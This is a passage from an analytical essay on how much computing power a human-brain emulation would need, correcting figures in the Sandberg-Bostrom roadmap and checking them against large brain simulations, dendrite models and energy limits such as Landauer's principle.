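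The electrophysiology entry of 1e22 FLOP/s errs in the opposite direction. Sandberg and Bostrom say that simulating a compartment takes 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond, close to the 1,200 that they quote from Eugene Izhikevich for the Hodgkin-Huxley model. At that rate, 1e15 compartments need 1e21 FLOP/s. Getting 1e22 requires counting the full 1,000 FLOPs at each of the ten steps within a millisecond. A separate calculation supports the lower figure. A brain of single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons needs about 1e17 FLOP/s, and using 10,000 compartments per neuron raises that to 1e21.

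Neither slip changes a forecast much. Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power per dollar to grow tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, and noted that needing ten times more computing power adds only about five years. They estimated that $1 million would buy the hardware for a spiking network by 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, and by 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. Correcting the total moves those dates to about 2023 and 2048.

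A factor of ten matters more to someone with a particular machine in mind. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen whose peak speed works out at about 2.7e18 FLOP/s. That is fast enough to run a spiking network the size of a human brain in real time according to the published figure, but almost four times too slow according to the corrected one.

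The slips also distort the comparison between the two levels. In the published table, going from a spiking network to electrophysiology multiplies the required computing power by 10,000, which delays sufficient hardware by 14 years on the supercomputer trend and 26 years on the other trend. After both corrections, the factor is 100 and the delay is about half as long.

Others have copied the figures without correcting them. AI Impacts lists 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s as the requirements for the three levels that the workshop considered most plausible. The roadmap contains a much larger error elsewhere, but it doesn't affect the table. Sandberg and Bostrom give the number of cubes in a divided brain as 1.4e-3/r³, where r is the side of a cube in metres. For cubes 10 micrometres wide this comes to 1.4e12, but they print 1.4e18, which is a million times too high.

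Both slips matter less than the assumption that the computer updates every synapse at every time step. The roadmap also has a formula, from a review of simulation software, for programs that update neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrives:

FLOP/s = (update cost × neurons ÷ time step) + (spike cost × firing rate × neurons × synapses per neuron)

Suppose a spiking network has 1e11 neurons with 10,000 synapses each, and each neuron spikes once per second. If updating a neuron takes 10 FLOPs at each one-millisecond time step, and updating a synapse takes 10 FLOPs at each spike, the neurons need 1e15 FLOP/s and the synapses 1e16. The total of 1.1e16 FLOP/s is about 900 times lower than the corrected entry for a model with the same neurons and connections. This difference is also why a spiking network can fall within Carlsmith's range while the table puts it well above. The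 saving is possible only if nothing at a synapse needs calculating between spikes.

### Why the levels shouldn't be averaged

Different counts of a brain's synapses scatter around one true number, so averaging several good counts should bring the answer closer. People who choose different levels of detail may agree on every count, but they disagree about which parts of the brain's biology affect what it does.

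Sandberg and Bostrom frame the issue in terms of scale separation, which a system has when its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on exactly what its small parts are doing. A program can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits, without simulating the currents in its circuits, because small variations in current don't change the logic. Turbulent fluids have no scale separation, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small-scale motion too.

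The brain might have a separation at the synapse, in which case a short rule for how strongly each spike acts, and how that strength changes, could replace all the underlying chemistry. Or the separation might lie lower, so that a model needs the concentrations of chemicals but can ignore individual molecules. If there is no separation at any practical scale, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

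Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap contains evidence both for and against the need to model the brain in fine detail. Researchers have linked about 200 chemical species to changes in synaptic strength, but many of these may be parallel ways of doing the same few jobs. Izhikevich's simple model reproduces 21 features of real neurons' firing, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model reproduces 19 and takes about ninety times as much arithmetic. So a simple rule can sometimes replace a biological model that takes much more computation. But people had to understand the biology fairly well before they could find the rule, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones for this reason.

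Suppose someone thinks an emulation is equally likely to require modeling the brain as a spiking network, at 1e19 FLOP/s, or modeling its metabolome, at 1e25. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 1e22, is a thousand times more than the spiking network needs and a thousand times less than the metabolome needs. It is also the published figure for electrophysiology, a level this person has ruled out. An ordinary average, 5e24, depends almost entirely on the higher number. A more useful estimate gives a separate total for each level, with the probability that the level is the right one.

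The right level also depends on what the emulation is for. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish software that shows basic brain activity, such as deep sleep, from software that behaves and learns like a typical member of the species. An emulation of an individual must keep most of that person's memories and skills, and a stricter standard requires that it could do the person's job. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain needs at least a spiking network, and that capturing everything ion channels and cell chemistry contribute probably needs the metabolome or finer. Others at the workshop thought individuality would need electrophysiology.

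### The workshop poll and Sandberg's model

The organisers held an informal poll at the workshop on how much detail emulation would require. The consensus was somewhere between a spiking network and the metabolome, and the published table's estimates of computing power for those two levels differ by seven orders of magnitude. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, while two others thought that some elements might need modelling at the level of protein complexes, at least at first.

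The poll is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general believe. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, so the four dissenters may have been close to a third of those who voted. The participants included the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord. Carlsmith suspects that strong selection effects shaped who attended. A researcher who thinks that emulation would require modelling every molecule, or that it could never work, has little reason to attend a workshop on how to do it, so the results are probably skewed towards levels of detail that look feasible.

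*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) later used the poll as an input to a forecast of when emulation will arrive. It simulated 100,000 futures. For each one, it drew a level of detail at random from a bell curve centred near electrophysiology, with a spread of one level, and looked up the computing power for that level. It also drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for the price of computing, and dates for progress in scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrived once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready.

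Drawing the level at random avoids the mistake of averaging, because each future has one definite level. The bell curve is harder to justify. If it is centred exactly on electrophysiology and each draw is rounded to the nearest level, about 38% of futures use electrophysiology, 24% use the spiking network and another 24% use the metabolome. Fewer than 1% need the states of protein complexes or anything finer, although two participants in a small workshop thought such detail might be necessary.

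Sandberg describes his model as mostly a combination of his own guesses. In the futures where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. In 20% of futures, the hardware never became good enough. That share rose to 51% when he used a different set of historical computer prices, so it depends heavily on how one extends the price trend.

The paper may also contain a unit error. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it takes more than 1e27 MIPS, which he roughly equates with the proteome. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, so 1e27 MIPS is 1e33 instructions per second. The roadmap's figure for the proteome is 1e26 FLOP/s. The wrong unit may appear only in Sandberg's sentence. But if the program compared FLOP/s directly with MIPS, it made emulation look about a million times harder than intended.

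The failure rate suggests a millionfold error in the estimate. Electrophysiology at 1e22 FLOP/s needs roughly 1e16 MIPS, or about 3e8 MIPS per dollar on a budget of $30 million. By 2100, 95% of the hardware paths exceed 1.3e9 MIPS per dollar, so very few futures at this level of detail should fail for lack of hardware. At the roadmap's rates of progress, a millionfold error would delay the hardware by 22 to 38 years.

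### Simulations up to 2026

Large simulations give a more direct check on the table, because their builders can measure how much arithmetic the simulations use. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 1e11 neurons and 1e15 synapses on 27 processors, and one second of brain activity took 50 days. A year later, Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons, with six compartments each, on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, and one second of activity took 5,942 seconds.

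Simulating the complete brain of a small animal is now feasible. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can simulate an insect's entire nervous system. Models of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, take their wiring from a complete map of its connections. They have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

The most detailed large simulation of a mammalian brain covers the mouse cortex. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced it in November. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and runs on the Fugaku supercomputer. The program models each neuron as a tree of many compartments and calculates the ion flows and voltage in each compartment, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. A blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025),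 puts the computing time at about 32 seconds per simulated second.

We can use this simulation to check the entry for electrophysiology. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated performance of 7.31e15 FLOP/s for the simulation. If that figure and the 32 seconds describe the same run, simulating one second of mouse cortex took about 2.3e17 FLOPs, or 2.6e10 per neuron. At that rate, simulating 86 billion human neurons in real time would need about 2e21 FLOP/s. Scaling by the number of synapses instead gives 9e20 to 9e21 FLOP/s.

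Both results are closer to the recalculated 1e21 than to the published 1e22, though the top of the synapse range nearly reaches the published figure. Scaling by neurons probably gives too high a result, because most human neurons are outside the neocortex and many of them are small cells with few branches. Even so, the agreement is good for an entry that its makers called debatable. It supports the estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a brain at the level of electrophysiology, but it doesn't show that an emulation needs that level of detail.

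A simpler model of the same animal needs far less computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain would take about 1e14 FLOP/s if each neuron were modeled with one to five compartments, or 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron. The Fugaku simulation used at least 6,000 and up to almost 90,000 times as much per neuron.

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain use the simpler kind of neuron model. In 2024, the Digital Brain project simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs Fugaku, presented a simulation of about 86 billion neurons at Expo 2025 in Osaka. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's computing nodes. Their neurons are "leaky integrate-and-fire" units, which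 add up incoming signals, gradually lose the accumulated voltage and fire when it reaches a threshold.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 1e11 | 1e15 | Spiking | 27 processors | 50 days |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues, 2006 | 2.2e7 | 1.1e10 | 6 compartments | Blue Gene | 5,942 seconds |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9e6 | 2.6e10 | Many compartments | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 seconds |
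| CerebroSim, 2026 | 8.6e10 | 1e14 | Integrate-and-fire | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

Feng and colleagues report that the main part of the simulation ran for about 2,900 seconds at 24.44e15 FLOP/s, which is about 7e19 FLOPs in total. They don't report how long a period of brain activity it covered. If the program did 10 FLOPs per synapse every millisecond, as in the roadmap's table, that total would cover 70 seconds of activity. If it calculated synapses only when spikes arrived, at one spike per second, the total would cover about ten hours. Knowing the simulated time would show which way of counting is closer to the computation that working software needs.

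### What limited them

Feng and colleagues' simulation ran at about 1% of the combined peak of the LineShine nodes it used, which is 2.2e18 FLOP/s, so the arithmetic units were idle for most of the run. The mouse simulation used less than 2% of the 4e17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith gives for Fugaku. A computer whose peak speed only matches the arithmetic a model needs could therefore be fifty or a hundred times too slow.

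Much of the waiting on LineShine was for memory. When a spike arrives, the program has to find the affected synapses among trillions, and then does very little arithmetic on each. The whole-brain model also needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Together, those nodes have about 2,650 terabytes.

Communication between nodes was also an obstacle. Spikes travel in messages averaging 357 bytes, but the network is efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues bundled spikes going in the same direction and used the brain's delays to send some of them early. This improved the program's performance by 59% to 262% over standard communication software.

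A later simulation saved memory by regenerating synapses from random numbers instead of storing them, as Izhikevich had done. In a test on a small part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. But the method works only if the synapses never change and their strengths come from a formula. A person's synapses change with experience and follow no known formula, so an emulation would have to store them. For this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom had already called Izhikevich's simulation ill suited to emulation.

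Feng and colleagues' simulation has as many neurons as a human brain, but it doesn't emulate any particular person's brain, and a larger computer wouldn't supply the missing biological detail. They used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each small region and the likelihood of connections between regions, but drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random. They left out learning because they judged the evidence too thin to set its parameters across a whole brain. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans.

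Little of the data needed to emulate a mammal's brain exists. The largest pieces of mouse and human brain with dense wiring data are each about a cubic millimetre. The mouse piece contains about 120,000 neurons, and people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in the human piece. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. They scored existing simulations on ten aspects of realism, and none did well on all ten.

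One proposal is to use worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies to find out how much detail an emulation needs. Researchers could collect the wiring, activity and molecular make-up of the same individual, then leave out one kind of detail at a time and check whether the simulation still predicts what the animal's neurons do. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a similar test in 2008, which was to build one model at the finest possible resolution and measure how far a coarser model can depart from it before the behaviour changes.

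## When a minor part makes up most of the total

A part can make up most of an estimate because it does most of the relevant computation, or only because of how the estimator counted it. Computer chips are a good example, since engineers know what every part does. A V100 has about 2e10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 1e9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick. Carlsmith points out that this would give 2e19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's real speed. Many transistors must switch together to perform one FLOP, and others only store or move data.

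Estimates for brains can go wrong in the same way. Simulating single molecules takes up nearly all the computation in the most detailed simulations, and tiny animals such as worms can account for most of an estimate for all of evolution. In each case the estimator needs to know whether the part that dominates the total affects the result.

Two tests help show whether such a part matters. The removal test is to leave the part out and see whether the result changes. The replacement test is to use a model of the part that needs less computing power and see whether the result stays the same. The result here is whatever the estimate is about, such as performing the brain's tasks or behaving like a particular person, so a part can be irrelevant to one estimate and essential to another.

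A part can also be essential and still need very little computation. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change the activity of whole groups of neurons, can transform what a circuit does, so a model without them would behave differently. But the model might need only one number, the chemical's level, for thousands of neurons. Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that such global signals may be very important to how a model works without adding much to its computation.

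Suppose a part makes up a share s of the total, and a cheaper model of it takes 1/k of the computation. Using the cheaper model divides the total by

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If a part makes up 99% of the total, replacing its model with one that needs a thousandth of the computation reduces the total by a factor of 91. If the part makes up only 10%, the same change reduces the total by a tenth. The tests are therefore worth doing only for the largest parts.

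One working model that needs little computing power is enough to settle the replacement test. Many failed attempts are much weaker evidence, since a better model may exist that nobody has found. The removal test can mislead when one part can do another's job. If two chemical pathways do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, even though removing both may be disastrous.

### Idle synapses

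Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With 1e15 synapses and 1,000 steps per second, that is 1e18 updates per second. But if each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, only 1e14 to 1e15 spikes arrive per second, so at least 99.9% of the updates are for synapses that have not just received a spike.

In the simplest model, an update without a spike adds zero to the receiving neuron's voltage. A program that skips these updates gets exactly the same voltages, so idle synapses are irrelevant by the removal test. Carlsmith's baseline range depends on this.

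The number of updates also depends on the time step the modeller chooses. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the same synapses need 1e19 updates per second. Carlsmith cites a study in which networks of simple neurons needed steps of about a thousandth of a millisecond to reproduce some of their behaviour, which would raise the count to 1e21. The number of spikes is the same whatever the step. If part of an estimate grows a thousandfold with no change in the brain's activity, its size is mostly a result of the method.

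Real synapses are less simple, because the effect of a spike fades gradually. Modellers often describe the fading with an exponential:

s(t + Δt) = s(t) × e^(−Δt/τ)

After n steps without a spike, a synapse's remaining effect is s × e^(−nΔt/τ), where s is the effect at the start of those steps, Δt is the time step and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. A program can work this out in a single calculation. The receiving neuron needs the sum of these effects at every step. If the effects of all its synapses fade at the same rate, their sum fades at that rate too, so a program can apply the fading with one multiplication per step instead of 10,000.

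This shortcut fails for some synapses. The current through NMDA receptors, which are common on the receiving side, also depends on the receiving neuron's voltage at that moment. A model might have to track each of these synapses separately until the spike's effect ends. If that takes 100 milliseconds, each spike needs 100 updates, and 1e15 synapses need 1e16 to 1e17 updates per second, which is still 10 to 100 times fewer than 1e18.

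Learning is a more serious difficulty, because it may require synapses to monitor activity constantly. If every synapse does something each millisecond that no formula can skip, then 1e18 updates is the right count. Carlsmith lists this first among the ways his range could be too low, and says that his estimate depends heavily on the choice to count spikes.

A real computer may also perform idle updates that the task doesn't need. Ordinary chips are good at repeating one operation on long rows of numbers, even when most of the numbers are zeros. Engineers have begun to design chips that skip the zeros, and a simulator that IBM researchers described in 2009 already skipped idle synapses. Someone buying a machine today may have to pay for some idle updates, but those updates are weak evidence of how much computation the brain's work requires.

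The method of counting matters for firing decisions too. The figure of about 1e17 FLOP/s for the Hodgkin-Huxley model assumes that the model runs continuously, at 1,200 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond. Rahul Sarpeshkar seems to count the same 1,200 FLOPs only when a neuron spikes. At one spike per second, that would be 1.2e14 FLOP/s, a thousand times less. Paul Christiano suggested a compromise, in which a program collects a neuron's inputs over several time steps and then calculates which spikes the neuron would have sent. This saving is less certain than the one for idle synapses, because a program has to do some calculation to determine whether a neuron has spiked.

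### Dendrites

Whether dendrites add much to the total also depends on what the estimator counts. In Dario Amodei's example, dividing a neuron's 1,000 inputs among ten branches, or subunits, adds only 11% to the computation. That example counts every input at every step. Suppose instead that only arriving spikes count, and that each input receives one spike per second. On average, one spike then arrives per millisecond, and the neuron without subunits takes 11 FLOPs per millisecond, one for the spike and ten for the final nonlinear operation.

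| Subunits | FLOPs per millisecond, counting every input | FLOPs per millisecond, counting arriving spikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,010 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,120 | 121 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 1,111 |
| 1,000 | 12,010 | 11,011 |

A hundred subunits add 1,100 FLOPs in both columns. This roughly doubles the neuron's computation if we count every input, but multiplies it by 101 if we count only arriving spikes. For 1e11 neurons, the larger figure in that row's last column comes to 1.1e17 FLOP/s, just above the top of Carlsmith's range. Dendrites therefore make up nearly the whole total if we count spikes at synapses but recalculate every subunit each millisecond.

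Some of this computation is also unnecessary. If the effect of a spike lasts 20 milliseconds, about 20 recent spikes are spread over the 100 subunits, and on average about 18 subunits have received at least one. Recalculating only those takes about 210 FLOPs per millisecond instead of 1,111. A neuron may also need fewer than 100 subunits. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, recalled estimates that about five would be enough, which would take 66 FLOPs per millisecond even if all five were recalculated every millisecond.

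Leaving dendrites out altogether probably changes the result. In one experiment that Carlsmith lists, researchers fitted artificial networks to a detailed model of a cortical neuron. A network with a separate layer for the dendrites explained 94% of the variation in the neuron's responses, compared with 82% for a network without that layer. In recordings from living rats, dendrites produced their own spikes five to ten times as often as the cell body did. These spikes use a lot of energy, so they probably do something useful.

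An important part of a brain can take little computing power to replace. One example is a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Researchers think the electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body carry out a few mathematical operations, such as taking a logarithm and multiplying. Simulating those processes in detail would take a great deal of arithmetic, but a program could do the same job by performing those operations directly.

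### A deep network for one neuron

The main evidence that dendrites need far more computation comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, whose work is the source of the 2e21 FLOP/s figure for a whole brain. They trained an artificial network to predict the spikes and voltage of a simulated pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron in the cortex, to the millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith worked out how many multiplications it performs for each millisecond of activity:

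first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels ≈ 5.7 million

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

He rounds the sum to 10 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s, and 1e11 such networks take 2e21 FLOP/s.

More than half of this computation is in the first layer, which takes the incoming spikes as input and therefore mostly multiplies by zero. If each input carries one spike per second, skipping the zeros would cut the first layer's computation by a factor of about a thousand and the total by about 60%, without changing the output.

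As Beniaguev and colleagues said, the size of a network that works is only an upper bound on what the task requires. Training found one set of connections that reproduced the cell's behavior, but a better design might do it with far fewer. Their design was also a poor match for a neuron because it had no memory. It had to compute the cell's state from a window of recent inputs, whereas a real neuron carries its state forward from one moment to the next.

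*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a much smaller model, an artificial neuron with about 20 memory units, each a number that fades at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network combines the new inputs with these numbers and updates them. With 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the earlier model, it reached the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had set as good enough. A second version, which first adds up the inputs on each branch of the dendrite, needed 8,104 parameters. The smallest version that reached that accuracy had 5,329.

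The FLOP figures in the last four rows of the table are calculated from parameter counts. These models use each parameter about once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. The first two rows are Carlsmith's estimates, and he calls the one for the detailed simulation very loose.

| Model of the same pyramidal cell | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
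| Detailed biological simulation | – | 1e13 | 1e24 |
| Seven-layer network | 10 million | 2e10 | 2e21 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 5e8 | 5e19 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | 1e8 | 1e19 |
| Version with branches | 8,104 | 1.6e7 | 1.6e18 |
| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 1.1e7 | 1.1e18 |

The total falls by a factor of about a million from the top of the table to the bottom, though the cell is the same throughout. The total for the smallest version can be reduced further. Of its 5,329 parameters, 2,925 are synaptic weights, which need no arithmetic until a spike arrives. The effects of its inputs all fade at the same rate, so one running sum per branch is enough to track them. The remaining 2,400 or so parameters are used each millisecond, which takes roughly 5e6 FLOP/s per neuron and 5e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

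This is about 4,000 times less than 2e21, but still five times the top of Carlsmith's range. It is probably too high for a whole brain, since most neurons are much smaller than this one. If only the 19 billion neurons of the neocortex needed such a model, the total would be about 9e16 FLOP/s.

Spieler and colleagues also removed parts of their model to see which ones it needed. Its predictions became much worse without the small network's hidden layer, which lets inputs affect each other in nonlinear ways, but simply adding the inputs within each branch did not make them worse. So for this cell, the interactions between branches seem to matter, while those within a branch can be very simple. The version with branches also needs information about which inputs are neighbours, and its predictions are worse if the inputs are scrambled.

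Simpler models fell short of the passing score, which the researchers chose themselves. Spieler and colleagues fitted a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind used in the largest brain simulations, to the same data. They compared pairs of milliseconds, one with a spike and one without, and counted how often each model gave the higher chance of a spike to the one that had it. The simple neuron got about 9% of pairs wrong, and the smallest version with branches got 0.85% wrong. This difference matters only if the brain depends on it.

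The target was itself only a simulation, so a model of a real cell may need more computation than any row in the table lists. None of these figures includes learning.

A neuron also may not be able to do everything that a network imitating it can. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't do a supercomputer's work even though predicting it may take a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by teaching a single living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimates, but Christiano was very sceptical that the experiment would work.

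Artificial networks allow an easier experiment. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of leaky memory neurons, first changing the number of memory units in each neuron while keeping the number of neurons fixed, then changing the number of neurons while keeping the memory units in each fixed. This comparison can show whether complex neurons achieve anything that a larger number of simple ones can't, at least on the tasks tested.

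### The cerebellum

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that is important for movement, is a hard case for the removal test. It has about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total, but only about 10% of its mass and less than 10% of its energy use. If an estimate assumes that every neuron does the same amount of computation, the cerebellum will account for 80% of the total.

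The cerebellum's share of the brain's synapses is probably much smaller than its share of the neurons. About 50 billion of its neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and have few synapses each. If each received ten connections, they would have 5e11 in total, at most 0.5% of the brain's synapses. Granule cells signal to larger cells, which have many more synapses, so the cerebellum's true share is higher. Carlsmith says only that it may be well below the cerebellum's 80% share of the neurons. In an estimate based on spikes through synapses, the cerebellum could account for quite a small part of the total.

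A very small number of people are born without a cerebellum. Some reports describe people whose intelligence was only mildly affected or unaffected. A few describe people with no symptoms, although other researchers dispute those cases. Many people with the condition have trouble controlling their movements, and some have severe cognitive impairments.

These cases are weaker evidence than they might seem. A brain that develops without a cerebellum may use other regions to do some of the cerebellum's work, so a healthy adult who lost theirs could be much worse off. Operations on adults and children with severe epilepsy raise a similar problem. In one study of people who had one cerebral hemisphere removed or disconnected, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 patients. However, the disease may have left that hemisphere doing little useful work even before the operation.

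The answer also depends on which tasks the system must perform. A system that only answered written questions might not need anything like a cerebellum, but Carlsmith's estimate covers everything a brain can do, and he suggests that neurosurgery and calligraphy could depend on the cerebellum. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had kept such a large and resource-intensive structure for no reason. He therefore includes the cerebellum in his estimate.

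Whether to include the cerebellum has little effect on his estimate. If it made up 80% of the total, removing it would divide the total by five, which is less than one order of magnitude, and his range spans four. If it made up 10%, the change would be too small to notice. Using a simpler model for granule cells would improve the estimate more than deciding whether a brain needs a cerebellum.

### Glia and gap junctions

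A wrong count of glial cells can by itself distort an estimate of the brain's computation. Biologists long believed that the brain had ten glial cells for every neuron. If each glial cell needed as much computation as each neuron, glia would make up 91% of the total at that ratio. The real ratio is about one to one, which reduces their share to about half.

Even half is probably too much. One estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. But glia do take part in the brain's work. In zebrafish, the star-shaped glial cells called astrocytes build up evidence that the fish's current actions are failing, then make it change its behaviour. A model without them would miss this, but a slow running total for each cell might be enough to reproduce it. Some astrocyte signals follow neural activity within about 120 milliseconds, and many take seconds, so a program could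 update them far less often than neurons.

The best argument for a larger share is that astrocytes have so many contacts with synapses. One paper estimates that a human astrocyte affects about two million synapses. If astrocytes are 20% of roughly 85 billion glial cells and each affects that many synapses, they have 3.4e16 contacts in total, which is 34 times the highest usual count of synapses. The estimate therefore can't be typical of the whole brain unless dozens of astrocytes affect each synapse.

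A small number of gap junctions, the channels that form electrical synapses, could account for most of the computation if a program has to update them at every time step. Suppose there is one electrical synapse for every hundred ordinary synapses. If each ordinary synapse receives one spike per second and is updated only then, and the program takes a thousand steps per second, the electrical synapses would need about 91% of all the updates.

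Gap junctions do affect what some circuits do. In the mouse retina, for example, neurons connected by gap junctions work together to detect the front edge of a moving object. But gap junctions may be easy to simplify. Barak Pearlmutter expected them to be simple to model because their response is roughly linear and has no delay. In some circuits the connection is so fast that modellers treat the joined neurons as one, which removes the gap junctions and leaves fewer neurons to simulate. Stephen Larson was less optimistic. He thought gap junctions could help produce nearly chaotic activity that would take a lot of computation to simulate.

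### The case for keeping the detail

Calling a part irrelevant requires knowing what the brain does with it, and neuroscientists often don't know. Some therefore assume that all the biological detail matters until someone shows otherwise. Larson told Carlsmith that it was still unclear how much anyone could simplify the brain, so the most conservative estimate should be the default. Others, such as the neuroscientist Markus Meister, start with simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail is needed.

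The V100 chip at the start of this section also supports Larson's caution. Engineers can dismiss most of the 2e19 FLOP/s only because they know how the chip works. The transistor count alone would not lead them to the correct 1e14. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulation of a much simpler chip, the 6502 microprocessor, in which they could record and change every signal. The methods found interesting patterns but didn't reveal how the chip processed information, so they may also fail to show which parts of a brain matter.

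A model can also pass tests of one kind of behaviour and fail tests of another. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produce the rhythms that control its muscles. Simple models that treat each neuron as a single compartment reproduce these rhythms well, and can do so with very different synapse strengths. Most of the biological detail seems unnecessary for reproducing the rhythms, but Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Carlsmith that some of it lets the animal move smoothly from one rhythm to another, and that most models can't reproduce this.

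These are good reasons to keep studying the detail, but weaker reasons to expect it to need a lot of computation. Carlsmith separates how to do neuroscience from how to predict what it will find. Someone who demands proof that each simplification is safe will keep almost every detail, because such proof rarely exists. He argues that a high requirement isn't the best guess just because we can't rule it out.

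Larson's rule makes more sense for someone who has to buy a computer certain to be large enough, whereas a forecaster needs to know how likely each possibility is. For idle synapses, as for levels of detail, that means giving a separate total and probability for each assumption. The evidence for skipping idle synapses is fairly good, because the shortcut is exact in simple models. The evidence for using smaller models of dendrites is weaker, because those models have so far matched only a simulated cell.

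## Checks from energy, known circuits and communication

A check on a brain estimate is independent if it doesn't reuse the numbers that went into the estimate. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s comes from a synapse count, a firing rate and a guess at the FLOPs per spike. Another calculation that starts from the same synapse count will repeat any error in it, even if the rest of the calculation is different.

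Energy arguments can be circular too. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, while a brain uses about 10 watts. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, calculated the computing speed this claim implies. Computers at the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would power 4e20 operations per second. Krauss had apparently assumed a speed like this for the brain, and a different assumption would have produced a different power. A real test has to start from the brain's measured power and work out a limit on its computation.

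Most checks can detect errors in only one direction. A physical limit can show that an estimate is too high but never that it is too low. The same is true of a working machine, for the tasks it performs.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy needed to erase a bit. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. This halves the number of states the cell could be in. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Heat Q released into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore

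Q/T ≥ k ln 2, which gives Q ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is

1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules

Twenty watts would therefore allow at most 7e21 erasures per second. Sandberg got 1.6e22 because he took the minimum energy per erasure at body temperature to be 1.3e-21 joules. He seems to have mistakenly used the base-ten logarithm of 2, which is 0.301, instead of the natural logarithm, since the formula then gives that value. This raises his answer by a factor of 2.3, which hardly matters for a ceiling this high.

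Even 7e21 is an overestimate. Some estimates of the brain's power consumption are as low as 10 watts, and perhaps 40% of its energy goes to housekeeping, such as making proteins. Erasing a bit with the minimum energy takes an arbitrarily long time, as *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) explains, so any device that works at a useful speed must use more.

Some physicists dispute Landauer's principle. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews the objections, including a claim that a system entangled with its surroundings can lose information while absorbing heat. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert makes the narrower objection that Landauer's formula holds for two equally likely states and a single source of heat, and that other conditions need other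 formulas. The physicist Jess Riedel, by contrast, regards the principle as little more than a restatement of what temperature means. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), he is very confident that it limits the brain to about 1e22 erasures per second.

### From erasures to FLOP/s

Carlsmith needs two further premises to turn the limit on erasures into a limit on FLOP/s. The first is that the smallest useful operation in a brain erases at least one bit on average, and the second is that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation. If both are true, 7e21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

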